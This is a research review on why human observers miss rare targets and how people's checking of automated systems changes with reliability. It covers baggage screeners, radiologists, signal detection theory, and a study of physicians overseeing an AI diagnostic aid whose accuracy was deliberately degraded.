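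Later experiments removed this difference. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people search for a letter among 23 similar shapes. Everyone in this version of the task saw 240 displays for six seconds each, 24 minutes in all. The letter appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 40 percent for the other, and the 10 percent group still missed a larger share of the letters.

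The two effects also seem to be only loosely related within individuals. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a search for rare targets and a separate 15-minute vigilance task. How well students kept up their performance on the vigilance task correlated only weakly (0.29) with how well they found rare targets. This is weak evidence because the students as a group did not get worse during the vigilance task, so there was little decline to compare with their search performance.

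### Radiologists and airport screeners

Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care about a missed hammer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether specialists make the same errors in their real work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case as out of the ordinary. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

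The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the experimental session. All six radiologists in that session found seven of the fifteen cancers that their practice had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight. Time on watch is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, since the radiologists did better in a long, uninterrupted session.

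The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since one was real clinical work and the other was a test. In the clinic, each inserted case went to only one radiologist, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single observer. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the difference between the conditions. That is plausible, though people who know they are being tested may also try unusually hard. No one could run the ideal experiment, with high prevalence in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

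Newly trained airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which they examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. These items were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at detecting them in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Wolfe's review reports similar results for specialists who read cervical smears, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, does so for drivers looking for road hazards.

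### When to report and when to stop looking

A person searching a picture must decide whether there is enough evidence to call each object they look at a target and, if they have found nothing, when to give up. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects both decisions. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they stop looking sooner.

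Wolfe and Van Wert found evidence against a simpler explanation, that people get into the habit of answering "no" and press the key too quickly. They put targets in 98 percent of the bags, so a similar habit should have made people rush their "yes" answers. People raised more false alarms, as expected if they had loosened their criterion, but their "yes" answers were no faster than usual.

In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggested that most misses were slips of the finger. But Peltier and Becker note that two other groups failed to replicate this result, and that Mitroff later published evidence of the low-prevalence effect.

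When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on baggage screening. Becker and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment at 10 percent prevalence in which 76 percent of the misses were targets that people had never looked at. In the rest, people had looked straight at the target but failed to report it. The 76 percent is a share of all misses, and people also overlook some targets when targets are common, so it doesn't show how many of the extra misses when targets are rare came from giving up early.

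In Peltier and Becker's study, students who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate with rare targets (the correlation was 0.79), which is further evidence that stopping early matters.

But giving up early cannot be the whole explanation, because people also miss rare targets more often when they cannot end the search themselves. In the other half of their experiment, Becker and colleagues had the shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes. Participants pressed a key when they saw the target and otherwise kept watching, with no option to answer "absent" and move on. These participants found fewer targets overall than people who searched still pictures, but the effect of rarity was about as large.

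In a second experiment, everyone searched for two letters at once, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. Giving up early should have made people miss both letters about equally, but they missed more of the rarer one. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises a third threshold, which is how much attention an object must attract before people inspect it. This would explain how people can overlook a rare target without ending the search early.

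### The best criterion

A stricter criterion can be reasonable when signals are rare, because most items that look somewhat like a signal are not signals, and an observer who reports them all will usually be wrong. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how strict an observer should be.

Let *p* be the prevalence of signals, and let a miss cost C_miss and a false alarm cost C_fa. An item produces an amount of evidence *x*, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. Let S(x) and N(x) be the heights of the signal and non-signal curves at that point. The observer should report the item if staying silent has the higher expected cost:

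p × S(x) × C_miss > (1 − p) × N(x) × C_fa

Dividing both sides gives a condition on the ratio of the two heights:

S(x) / N(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_fa / C_miss]

If the curves are normal distributions with equal spread, their centres lie at +d′/2 and −d′/2, and the ratio S(x)/N(x) works out as *e* raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = [ln((1 − p) / p) + ln(C_fa / C_miss)] / d′

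The first logarithm depends only on how rare signals are, and the second only on the costs. Dividing by d′ means that prevalence and costs should most influence observers who can barely tell signals from non-signals, because they have little useful evidence.

The table applies the formula to an observer with a d′ of 3, who can tell signals from non-signals very well.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best *c* | Hits | False alarms |
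|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 0 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10% | same as a false alarm | 0.73 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 1.53 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | same as a false alarm | 2.30 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 93% | 6.7% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the observer should catch 93 percent of signals when half of the items are signals, but only about half of them when 1 percent are. Suppose she judges 10,000 items, 100 of which are signals. With the best criterion, she misses 51 signals and raises about 12 false alarms, for a total of about 63 errors. If she kept the criterion that was best at 50 percent prevalence, she would miss only 7 signals but raise about 660 false alarms.

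At 0.1 percent, those 10,000 items contain ten signals. The best observer finds about two of them and makes between eight and nine errors in all, compared with ten for someone who never reported anything. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, having someone watch would be almost pointless.

A miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is about a hundred times worse, that offsets the rarity of signals at a prevalence of 1 percent, and the observer should go back to catching 93 percent of them. She will then raise about seven false alarms for every signal she finds, which is acceptable when a miss does so much more harm.

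The rarer the signal, the worse a miss must be relative to a false alarm to justify a neutral criterion. Becker and colleagues cite a figure of one gun found per 116,394 airport screenings, though nobody knows how many guns get through. At that prevalence, a screener should use a neutral criterion only if missing a gun is more than 100,000 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. That may well be true of a gun on an aircraft, but the screener would then stop one harmless bag in fifteen, which few employers would be happy with.

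### How far people follow the rule

Real observers shift their criterion in the right direction when prevalence changes, but not far enough. Wolfe's volunteers in 2005 found 93 percent of the tools at 50 percent prevalence, the same as the observer in the table. At 1 percent prevalence they found 70 percent, whereas that observer should find 49 percent. If the volunteers' d′ stayed at 3, their criterion rose by about 0.95, while the formula gives a rise of 1.53.

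The volunteers may have cared more about misses than about false alarms. If the relative importance they gave the two errors stayed the same, it would move the best criterion by the same amount at every prevalence, so it would not affect how far the criterion should shift when prevalence changes.

The radiologists fell much further short of the shift the formula gives. Their false-positive rate was 27 percent in the experimental session and 20 percent in the clinic. With their hit rates, these give a *c* of −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in the clinic, a shift of 0.44, whereas the formula gives a shift of nearly 3 for observers with their sensitivity. They may have brought some of their clinical habits to the experiment, or treated false alarms as harmless there because no patient would be called back.

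The same figures also suggest that the criterion may not be all that changed. Calculated this way, d′ was 1.79 in the session and 1.37 in the clinic. If the radiologists had only become stricter, their false-positive rate should have fallen to about 10 percent, half the actual rate. The fall in d′ may be due to chance, because there were only fifty healthy cases and the difference in false positives between the two settings was not statistically significant. But d′ would also fall if busy radiologists sometimes stopped looking too soon.

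People respond to the consequences of their answers less readily than they should according to the formula. A summary of a grant to Wolfe's laboratory, published by Grantome, describes the shift in criterion as surprisingly hard to counteract by changing what people gain or lose from different answers. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But prevalence had the stronger effect when reward and prevalence favoured different targets.

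Evans and colleagues suggest that caution about reporting rare events is usually sensible but causes trouble in artificial tasks such as cancer screening. The calculations support this. They also show that if misses and false alarms were equally bad, people would be too ready to report rare signals. People miss too many in screening because a miss there is much worse than a false alarm, and they make too little allowance for the difference.

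### What the pooled studies show

The largest synthesis of this research, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance at low prevalence (1 to 30 percent) with performance at medium prevalence (40 to 60 percent). The searches ranged from letters on a screen to medical images and simulated baggage. Caruso and colleagues reported each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the medium-prevalence result minus the low-prevalence result, measured in standard deviations. A negative *g* for the criterion means that people were stricter when targets were rare.

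| | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The shift in criterion is very large by the standards of psychology, and Caruso and colleagues expect new studies to find at least some shift in the same direction. They found no reliable change in sensitivity. Both results agree with Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 vigilance experiment.

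The shift was larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right. This feedback added about 0.97 to the effect size, although the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Summaries given at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication. The shift also grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences.

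The kind of picture, the time limit and the observers' expertise made no reliable difference. The result for expertise fits the studies of radiologists and screeners. An earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz, of 37 comparisons from 13 publications, had found smaller shifts for simulated baggage than for simple shapes, but the newer analysis did not reproduce this difference.

The average of 1.80 is uncertain and the true average may well be smaller, though the direction of the effect seems secure. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier cause, and note that the range expected in new studies lies entirely below zero. But they calculated that range from the same published studies, so it does not account for any unpublished ones.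 They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the original papers did not report enough data.

A measurement problem could also exaggerate the shift. When an observer in the raw data had made no false alarms, Caruso and colleagues counted half a false alarm, the same correction that caused trouble for studies of the vigilance decrement. A low-prevalence condition usually has many more non-targets, so half a false alarm becomes a much smaller rate. If a person makes no false alarms in 100 target-free pictures at medium prevalence and none in 980 at low prevalence, the correction gives rates of 0.5 and 0.05 percent. If she finds the same share of targets in both conditions, her measured *c* rises by about 0.35 and her d′ by about 0.7, although she may not have changed at all. The correction could therefore also have hidden a real loss of sensitivity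 in some of these studies.

Giving up early should reduce measured sensitivity, as lapses did for Ruth, the invented baggage screener, but the pooled studies show no such loss on average. Either giving up early has a smaller effect than the eye-tracking results suggest, or something else, such as the correction for missing false alarms, has offset it.

### Extremely rare targets

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had a target in 2 to 5 percent of the pictures, and very few went below 1 percent. Laboratories can hardly go lower, because at one target in a thousand, a volunteer would have to judge 20,000 pictures to see twenty targets.

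Mitroff and Adam Biggs got around this by using data from a smartphone game, Airport Scanner, in which players search X-rayed bags for forbidden items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 kinds of forbidden item appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

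A stricter criterion alone would not produce such a steep fall, at least if misses and false alarms are weighted equally and all the items are equally easy to recognize. An observer who finds 92 percent of targets at a prevalence of 1 percent must, according to the formula, have a d′ of about 4.7, and should still find about 82 percent at a prevalence of 0.1 percent.

Mitroff suggests that players gave low priority to items they rarely saw, which resembles the third threshold that Becker and colleagues proposed. Players also had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, and some of those items may have been harder to see. The game did not assign frequencies to items at random, so its data cannot show how much each factor contributed to the misses.

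How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. Mitroff gives the example of mammography, where up to 1 percent of cases may show cancer but a particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Similarly, when a system can fail in many different ways, failures might make up 1 percent of cases overall while some kinds occur only once in several thousand.

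### When people see more instead of less

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. The change occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. In the terms used here, the criterion became looser as targets became rarer.

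Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference, since Levari's participants had received none. They showed people 600 coloured dots for half a second each. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, then the share dropped to 10 percent without announcement. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after each answer and once without.

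Once blue dots had become rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they did not. Sensitivity was largely unchanged in both cases. A second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people adopted the looser criterion only if they did the task without feedback first. Those who had just learned from feedback that targets were rare kept their strict criterion after the feedback stopped. In an online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) also found that the effects of prevalence and feedback persisted from one set of images to the next.

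Lyu and colleagues attribute both effects to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only how often they have said "blue". If they notice they are saying it less often, they may conclude they have become too strict and start to call more doubtful dots blue. With feedback, they also know about their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of the doubtful dots are purple, so more of their mistakes are false alarms, and they become stricter to avoid them.

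Feedback does more than prevent a looser criterion. When people received feedback and targets were rare, they failed to report even some of the bluest dots, which should have been obvious. They also answered slightly faster, so haste may account for some of these misses.

People searching for a particular object seldom adopt the looser criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which people became stricter only when they received feedback. Without it, they were more willing to report a hazard, but not enough to reverse the effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), experts and novices tried to pick out cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter with feedback and did not reliably change without it.

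The low-prevalence effect also doesn't always depend on feedback. In the 2024 experiments by Becker and colleagues, people searching for letters received no feedback and still missed more of the rare ones. A rough calculation from the meta-analysis also implies an average shift of at least 0.8 in studies without feedback.

The most likely way to reconcile these results is that people widen their idea of a target when its boundary is vague, targets become rarer during the task and nobody tells them whether they are right. Blue has no agreed boundary with purple, whereas a letter T is just as recognizable as a T when it is rare. People who see few targets from the start also have no earlier rate of "yes" answers to maintain. No experiment has varied all three conditions together, so this remains a conjecture.

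In real work, people usually get only partial feedback. A screener who stops a harmless bag finds out when a colleague opens it, but may never hear about a knife that got through. If noticing their mistakes makes people more reluctant to report a target, feedback that reveals mainly false alarms should make them even more reluctant. Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of partial feedback are unknown.

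## Do people check an automated system less when it is more reliable?

In the experiments on long watches and rare signals, people examined every item themselves, so automation complacency played no part. Several experiments support the usual account that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable, but the experiment most often cited for it found something different.

### What automation leaves for people to do

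The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial process control. She argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the role, but leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. In a largely automatic plant, the operator mostly watches the equipment and steps in when it goes wrong.

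Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's research that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She thought this made it humanly impossible to watch for unlikely faults. An automatic alarm could detect the faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

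Even an attentive operator may be unable to monitor an automated system effectively. A company installs automatic control because it performs better than a person, and then asks a person to judge whether it is performing well. If a computer considers more quantities than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

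The half-hour limit is about time on watch, and "impossible" goes too far, since observers in the older experiments still detected half or more of the signals after an hour or two. Bainbridge's remark about equipment with a long record of good performance is a claim about complacency that had little experimental support in 1983, and researchers took most of a decade to test it properly.

### The experiment with three tasks

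The best-known test first appeared in a short report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). The researchers gave 24 adults a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. An automated system handled the third task, which was to watch four gauges for faults.

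Each gauge's pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted away from the middle. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds.

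Reliability here meant the share of faults that the automation detected. It stayed at either 87.5 or 56.25 percent for half of the participants and switched between those levels every ten minutes for the other half.

| Automation | Faults it detected in ten minutes | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Alternating | 14 and 9 by turns | 2 and 7 by turns |

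Everyone first practised all three tasks by hand. The researchers then told them to concentrate on the target and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they would have to catch whatever it missed. The participants then worked for four half-hour sessions.

The researchers expected people to become more complacent with automation that never changed than with automation that kept changing. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter afterwards reinforces that view.

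The results matched the prediction. In the first ten minutes, the two groups' catch rates did not differ reliably. In every later period, people with alternating automation caught more failures, and after forty minutes they were catching over 80 percent. The catch rate of people with constant automation stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group then improved, but still caught fewer failures than the alternating group.

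This is good evidence of automation complacency. Both groups had detected faults well when working by hand. They also performed equally well on the target and fuel tasks, so neglect of those tasks cannot explain the alternating group's better detection. The rarity of failures cannot explain it either, because both groups faced an average of 4.5 failures in ten minutes.

### Why this is weaker than the usual summary

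The experiment found that automation whose reliability stayed constant impaired detection, but it found no effect of how reliable the automation was. People whose automation detected 87.5 percent of faults and people whose automation detected 56.25 percent did not differ reliably in how many failures they caught, a result Parasuraman and colleagues call somewhat surprising. People still often cite the experiment as proof that higher reliability makes people check less.

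The experiment could easily have missed such an effect. If the researchers divided the constant group evenly, each level had only six people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, the experiment would have needed the two averages to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large gap.

Both reliability levels were also low by the standards of real equipment. The automation missed one fault in eight at the higher level and nearly half at the lower, so it is odd that people relied on it at all.

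One possible explanation is that participants did not know how unreliable the automation was. A red light came on whenever the automation caught a fault, but there was no signal when it missed one. A participant busy with the fuel pumps might see nine red lights in ten minutes and none of the seven faults the automation missed, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. To this person, the less reliable system would have looked about as good as the more reliable one. People with alternating automation could have noticed that the red lights came on more often in some periods than in others, which would have been a reason to look more closely. This is conjecture, since the researchers did not ask participants how reliable they thought the automation was.

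The researchers had also told people to concentrate on the other two tasks, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version of the research, covers 40 people in all. In a second experiment, some of them had only the gauges to watch. They detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or changed. So complacency in these experiments depended on how people divided their attention, since those with three jobs neglected the one that a machine seemed to be doing.

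The 1992 report also describes an earlier experiment on supervising automation. Twenty-four people did the same three tasks by hand, and for eighteen of them the computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time. During those periods the computer occasionally made a small error, such as letting the target drift, which the participants had to notice and report afterwards. They reported 50 percent of the errors in tracking, 40 percent in the gauges and 25 percent in the fuel system. They may have noticed others but forgotten them before they could report them.

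### Comparing levels of reliability

However, May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even at low reliability, they still caught fewer failures than people who did the task by hand. This fits the idea that any automation reduces checking, and that more reliable automation reduces it further.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 people without flying experience operate a similar simulation with automation of low, moderate or high reliability, after 30 or 60 minutes of training with it. People whose automation was always highly reliable were more complacent and found the work less demanding at the end than at the beginning. This experiment had five times as many participants as the 1992 one, which makes it more likely that small groups caused the earlier null result.

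These experiments still used automation that failed fairly often. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, aimed for reliability closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. They did worst on the displays that took the most mental work to interpret.

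In both studies, people trusted more reliable automation more and monitored it less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), an earlier dissertation that seems to describe the same studies, also found that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored less well overall. Trust may have made them careless, but poor monitoring could also have raised their trust, because a person who misses a failure has, as far as they know, watched a system that never failed.

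Checking is also hard to compare across levels of reliability because more reliable automation leaves fewer failures to find. If people catch a smaller share of them, they may be checking the better system less, or they may be checking it just as often but missing more of the failures because they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

Results are mixed. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They detected failures about equally well on all three displays, but did worse when the workload was high.

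This may conflict less with the other studies than it seems. Someone who watches one system for half an hour has only that system to judge, while someone who watches three at once has to keep three separate records in mind and may find it easier to form one opinion of the whole set. The researchers conclude that people trust a set of displays as a whole by default. If so, people could watch a very reliable display more than they need to because the displays around it are poor, and watch a poor display too little because the others are good.

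### A single failure

Real equipment may run for weeks without failing, so some researchers have used only one failure per session. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman did this in 1996 with 36 students, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. Some students did all three flight tasks with the gauges automated, some only watched the automated gauges, and others did a simple visual task. The failure came early or late in a 30-minute session.

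| Task | Detected in manual practice | Detected in the automated session |
|---|---|---|
| All three flight tasks | 83% | 42% |
| Gauges alone | 83% | 58% |
| Simple visual task | 100% | 88% |

The drop from manual practice to the automated session is the evidence of complacency. It is largest for the students who had other work to do, as the earlier experiments would suggest. But students who only watched the gauges also missed about four failures in ten, whereas people with the same single task in the 1993 experiments missed very few. The obvious difference is that the 1993 participants faced several failures in half an hour and the students faced one. Having no other task may therefore protect people from complacency only when failures are fairly frequent.

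Students also caught fewer of the failures that came late in the session. That looks like a vigilance decrement, so the automated sessions combined all three effects: the students relied on a machine, they waited for a single signal, and some of them waited for most of half an hour. The manual practice also came first, so the students were fresher for it.

The percentages are less precise than they look. If the students were in equal groups of twelve, a group could not score 88 percent unless each student faced more than one failure. With two failures per student, each group would have 24 chances to detect a failure, and the gap between 42 and 58 percent would be four detections. The gap between 83 and 42 percent is harder to dismiss.

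*Near-Perfect Automation* describes a similar test in which 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34 percent of people noticed the miss, while 67 percent noticed the false alarm.

So people failed to notice the miss about twice as often as the false alarm, and about 2.5 times as often in the experiment with three displays. After a false alarm, the person need only look at what the machine flagged to see that nothing is there. When the machine misses something, the display looks the same as when all is well, so the person will notice only if they check without being prompted.

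A prompt does not always help, however. In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, people responded to a system's alerts about simulated recordings of unborn babies' heartbeats. The system had low reliability for one group, had high reliability for another, and made a single error for a third. Nobody in the third group rejected the one incorrect alert. The alert had just directed them to the recording, so a failure to look is a less natural explanation here, and they may instead have looked and believed the system.

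Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had found a more reassuring result in 1989. They asked people to monitor a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, with or without a computer aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce.

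Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that these people had shown no complacency because monitoring was their only task. That is reasonable, but the students in Molloy and Parasuraman's own study did poorly with only the gauges to watch. Having already seen the aid fail may matter as much, because it gives people good reason to watch the aid for the rest of the session. The students had no such warning. If this is right, how a person handles the first failure they ever meet is a poor guide to how they would handle the fifth.

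### Where people look

Most of these experiments measured how many failures people caught and inferred from this how much they had checked. This inference is risky because people can look at a gauge without noticing that it is wrong, just as people searching for rare targets sometimes look straight at one and fail to report it.

Eye-tracking measures checking more directly. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers using a computer aid that normally warned them when two aircraft were on course to conflict. On one occasion, the aid gave no warning. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who noticed it, which supports the idea that they missed it because they had checked less.

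In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, eye-tracking showed that people divided their gaze about equally among displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable throughout the experiment, so it did not show the same link with reliability. It would have been more efficient to look most at the least reliable display. Either people did not notice how much the displays differed or they did not act on it.

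There is little evidence on whether people who trust a machine more also look at it less, according to *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. The researchers had seen hints of such a link in their own earlier data, but nobody had formally analysed those data.

A cleaner method is to hide the information people need to check the machine until they open it. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this with a simulated life-support system in which an automatic aid diagnosed faults. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could open the readings needed to verify it. The researchers counted how many they opened, and defined complacency as the gap between the readings a person opened and those needed for a full check. By this definition, a person can be complacent even when the machine is right. An experiment that counts only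 missed failures cannot detect this, because skipping checks doesn't affect the count until the machine fails.

The definition also assumes that a full check is always the right amount, which is debatable when the machine is hardly ever wrong.

### More automation and more reliable automation

The meta-analysis most often cited in this debate, published by Onnasch and colleagues in 2014, is about how much of the work a machine does, not how reliably it does it. It pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A machine might only highlight relevant information, or it might also interpret the information, recommend an action or carry the action out. A machine at any of these levels can be reliable or unreliable.

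Most of the original papers did not report enough data for an ordinary meta-analysis, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by people's performance, counting only statistically significant differences. They then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely that ranking matched the degree of automation. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (average tau 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand (average tau −0.34 across nine experiments). With more automation, people also tended to know less about what was going on.

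These results are sometimes summarized as "the taller the tree, the harder it falls." They fit Bainbridge's concern about operators having to take over a task they no longer practise. But they show how well people cope after a complete breakdown. Someone who is out of practice may notice a breakdown at once and still handle it badly, so the results are only indirect evidence about checking.

The most striking figure, an average tau of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, calls for particular caution. Of the six experiments that compared machines that only provide information with machines that also choose an action, only two appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The figure seems to show that handing over decisions is especially dangerous, but both of those experiments came from the same group in Berlin, two of whose members co-wrote the meta-analysis.

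Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments were reasonably chosen but question how far they help with real work. They doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee.

### When a reliable system gets worse

If people adjust their checking to a system's reliability, they should check more when it starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), with 30 physicians, 18 final-year medical students and an AI system that judged heart sounds. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent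 accurate in earlier tests, but they had written its recommendations themselves. They made 90 percent of the recommendations correct in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and classify the recording on their own first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. This second procedure is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they receive advice. It also recorded how well those physicians did without help.

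| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Physicians' accuracy with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Confidence in their own answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |

Physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI itself when it was working well. They outperformed it as it got worse, but in the last three blocks they did worse than physicians judging the same recordings without help. Unaided judgements did not get reliably worse from one block to the next, so fatigue and time on watch are unlikely to explain the decline. The rarity of errors cannot explain it either, because the AI made more errors as the test went on.

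In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right exactly when they rejected the advice. Their accuracy of 58 percent means they caught 58 percent of the AI's errors and accepted the other 42 percent, or 200 of the 480 recommendations.

After the test, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The physicians' trust fell by less than 0.4 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

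The early part of the decline would have been hard for anyone to notice. Nothing in the procedure told the physicians the correct answers, so they could judge the AI only by how often it disagreed with them. Let *q* be a physician's accuracy without help and *r* the AI's accuracy. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that they disagree on a recording is

r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q

For a physician who is right 80 percent of the time, this gives the following number of disagreements in each block of ten.

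| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

Even while the AI was working well, such a physician would disagree with it four or more times in ten in nearly a quarter of blocks by chance, so a rise from 2.6 to 4.4 disagreements might well seem like bad luck. Eight disagreements in ten would almost never happen by chance with a good system, and by then a physician who trusted their own ears should have known that something was wrong. In the last block, the researchers also gave another clue by pairing each sound with a visual display from a different recording.

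Many of the physicians seem to have doubted themselves instead. Those who first answered without help became less confident in their unaided answers, even though these were no less accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians attributed the disagreements to their own mistakes because the AI was advertised as 96 percent accurate.

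Requiring physicians to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, those physicians did worse, at 52 percent against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. A simple comparison of the two groups in that block gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, so the difference may be due to chance.

The trial cannot show whether high reliability at the start made the physicians less watchful, because it had no group whose AI was unreliable from the beginning or stayed at 90 percent. The decline in reliability was also much steeper than most real ones, and the physicians had no patients or other tasks to distract them.

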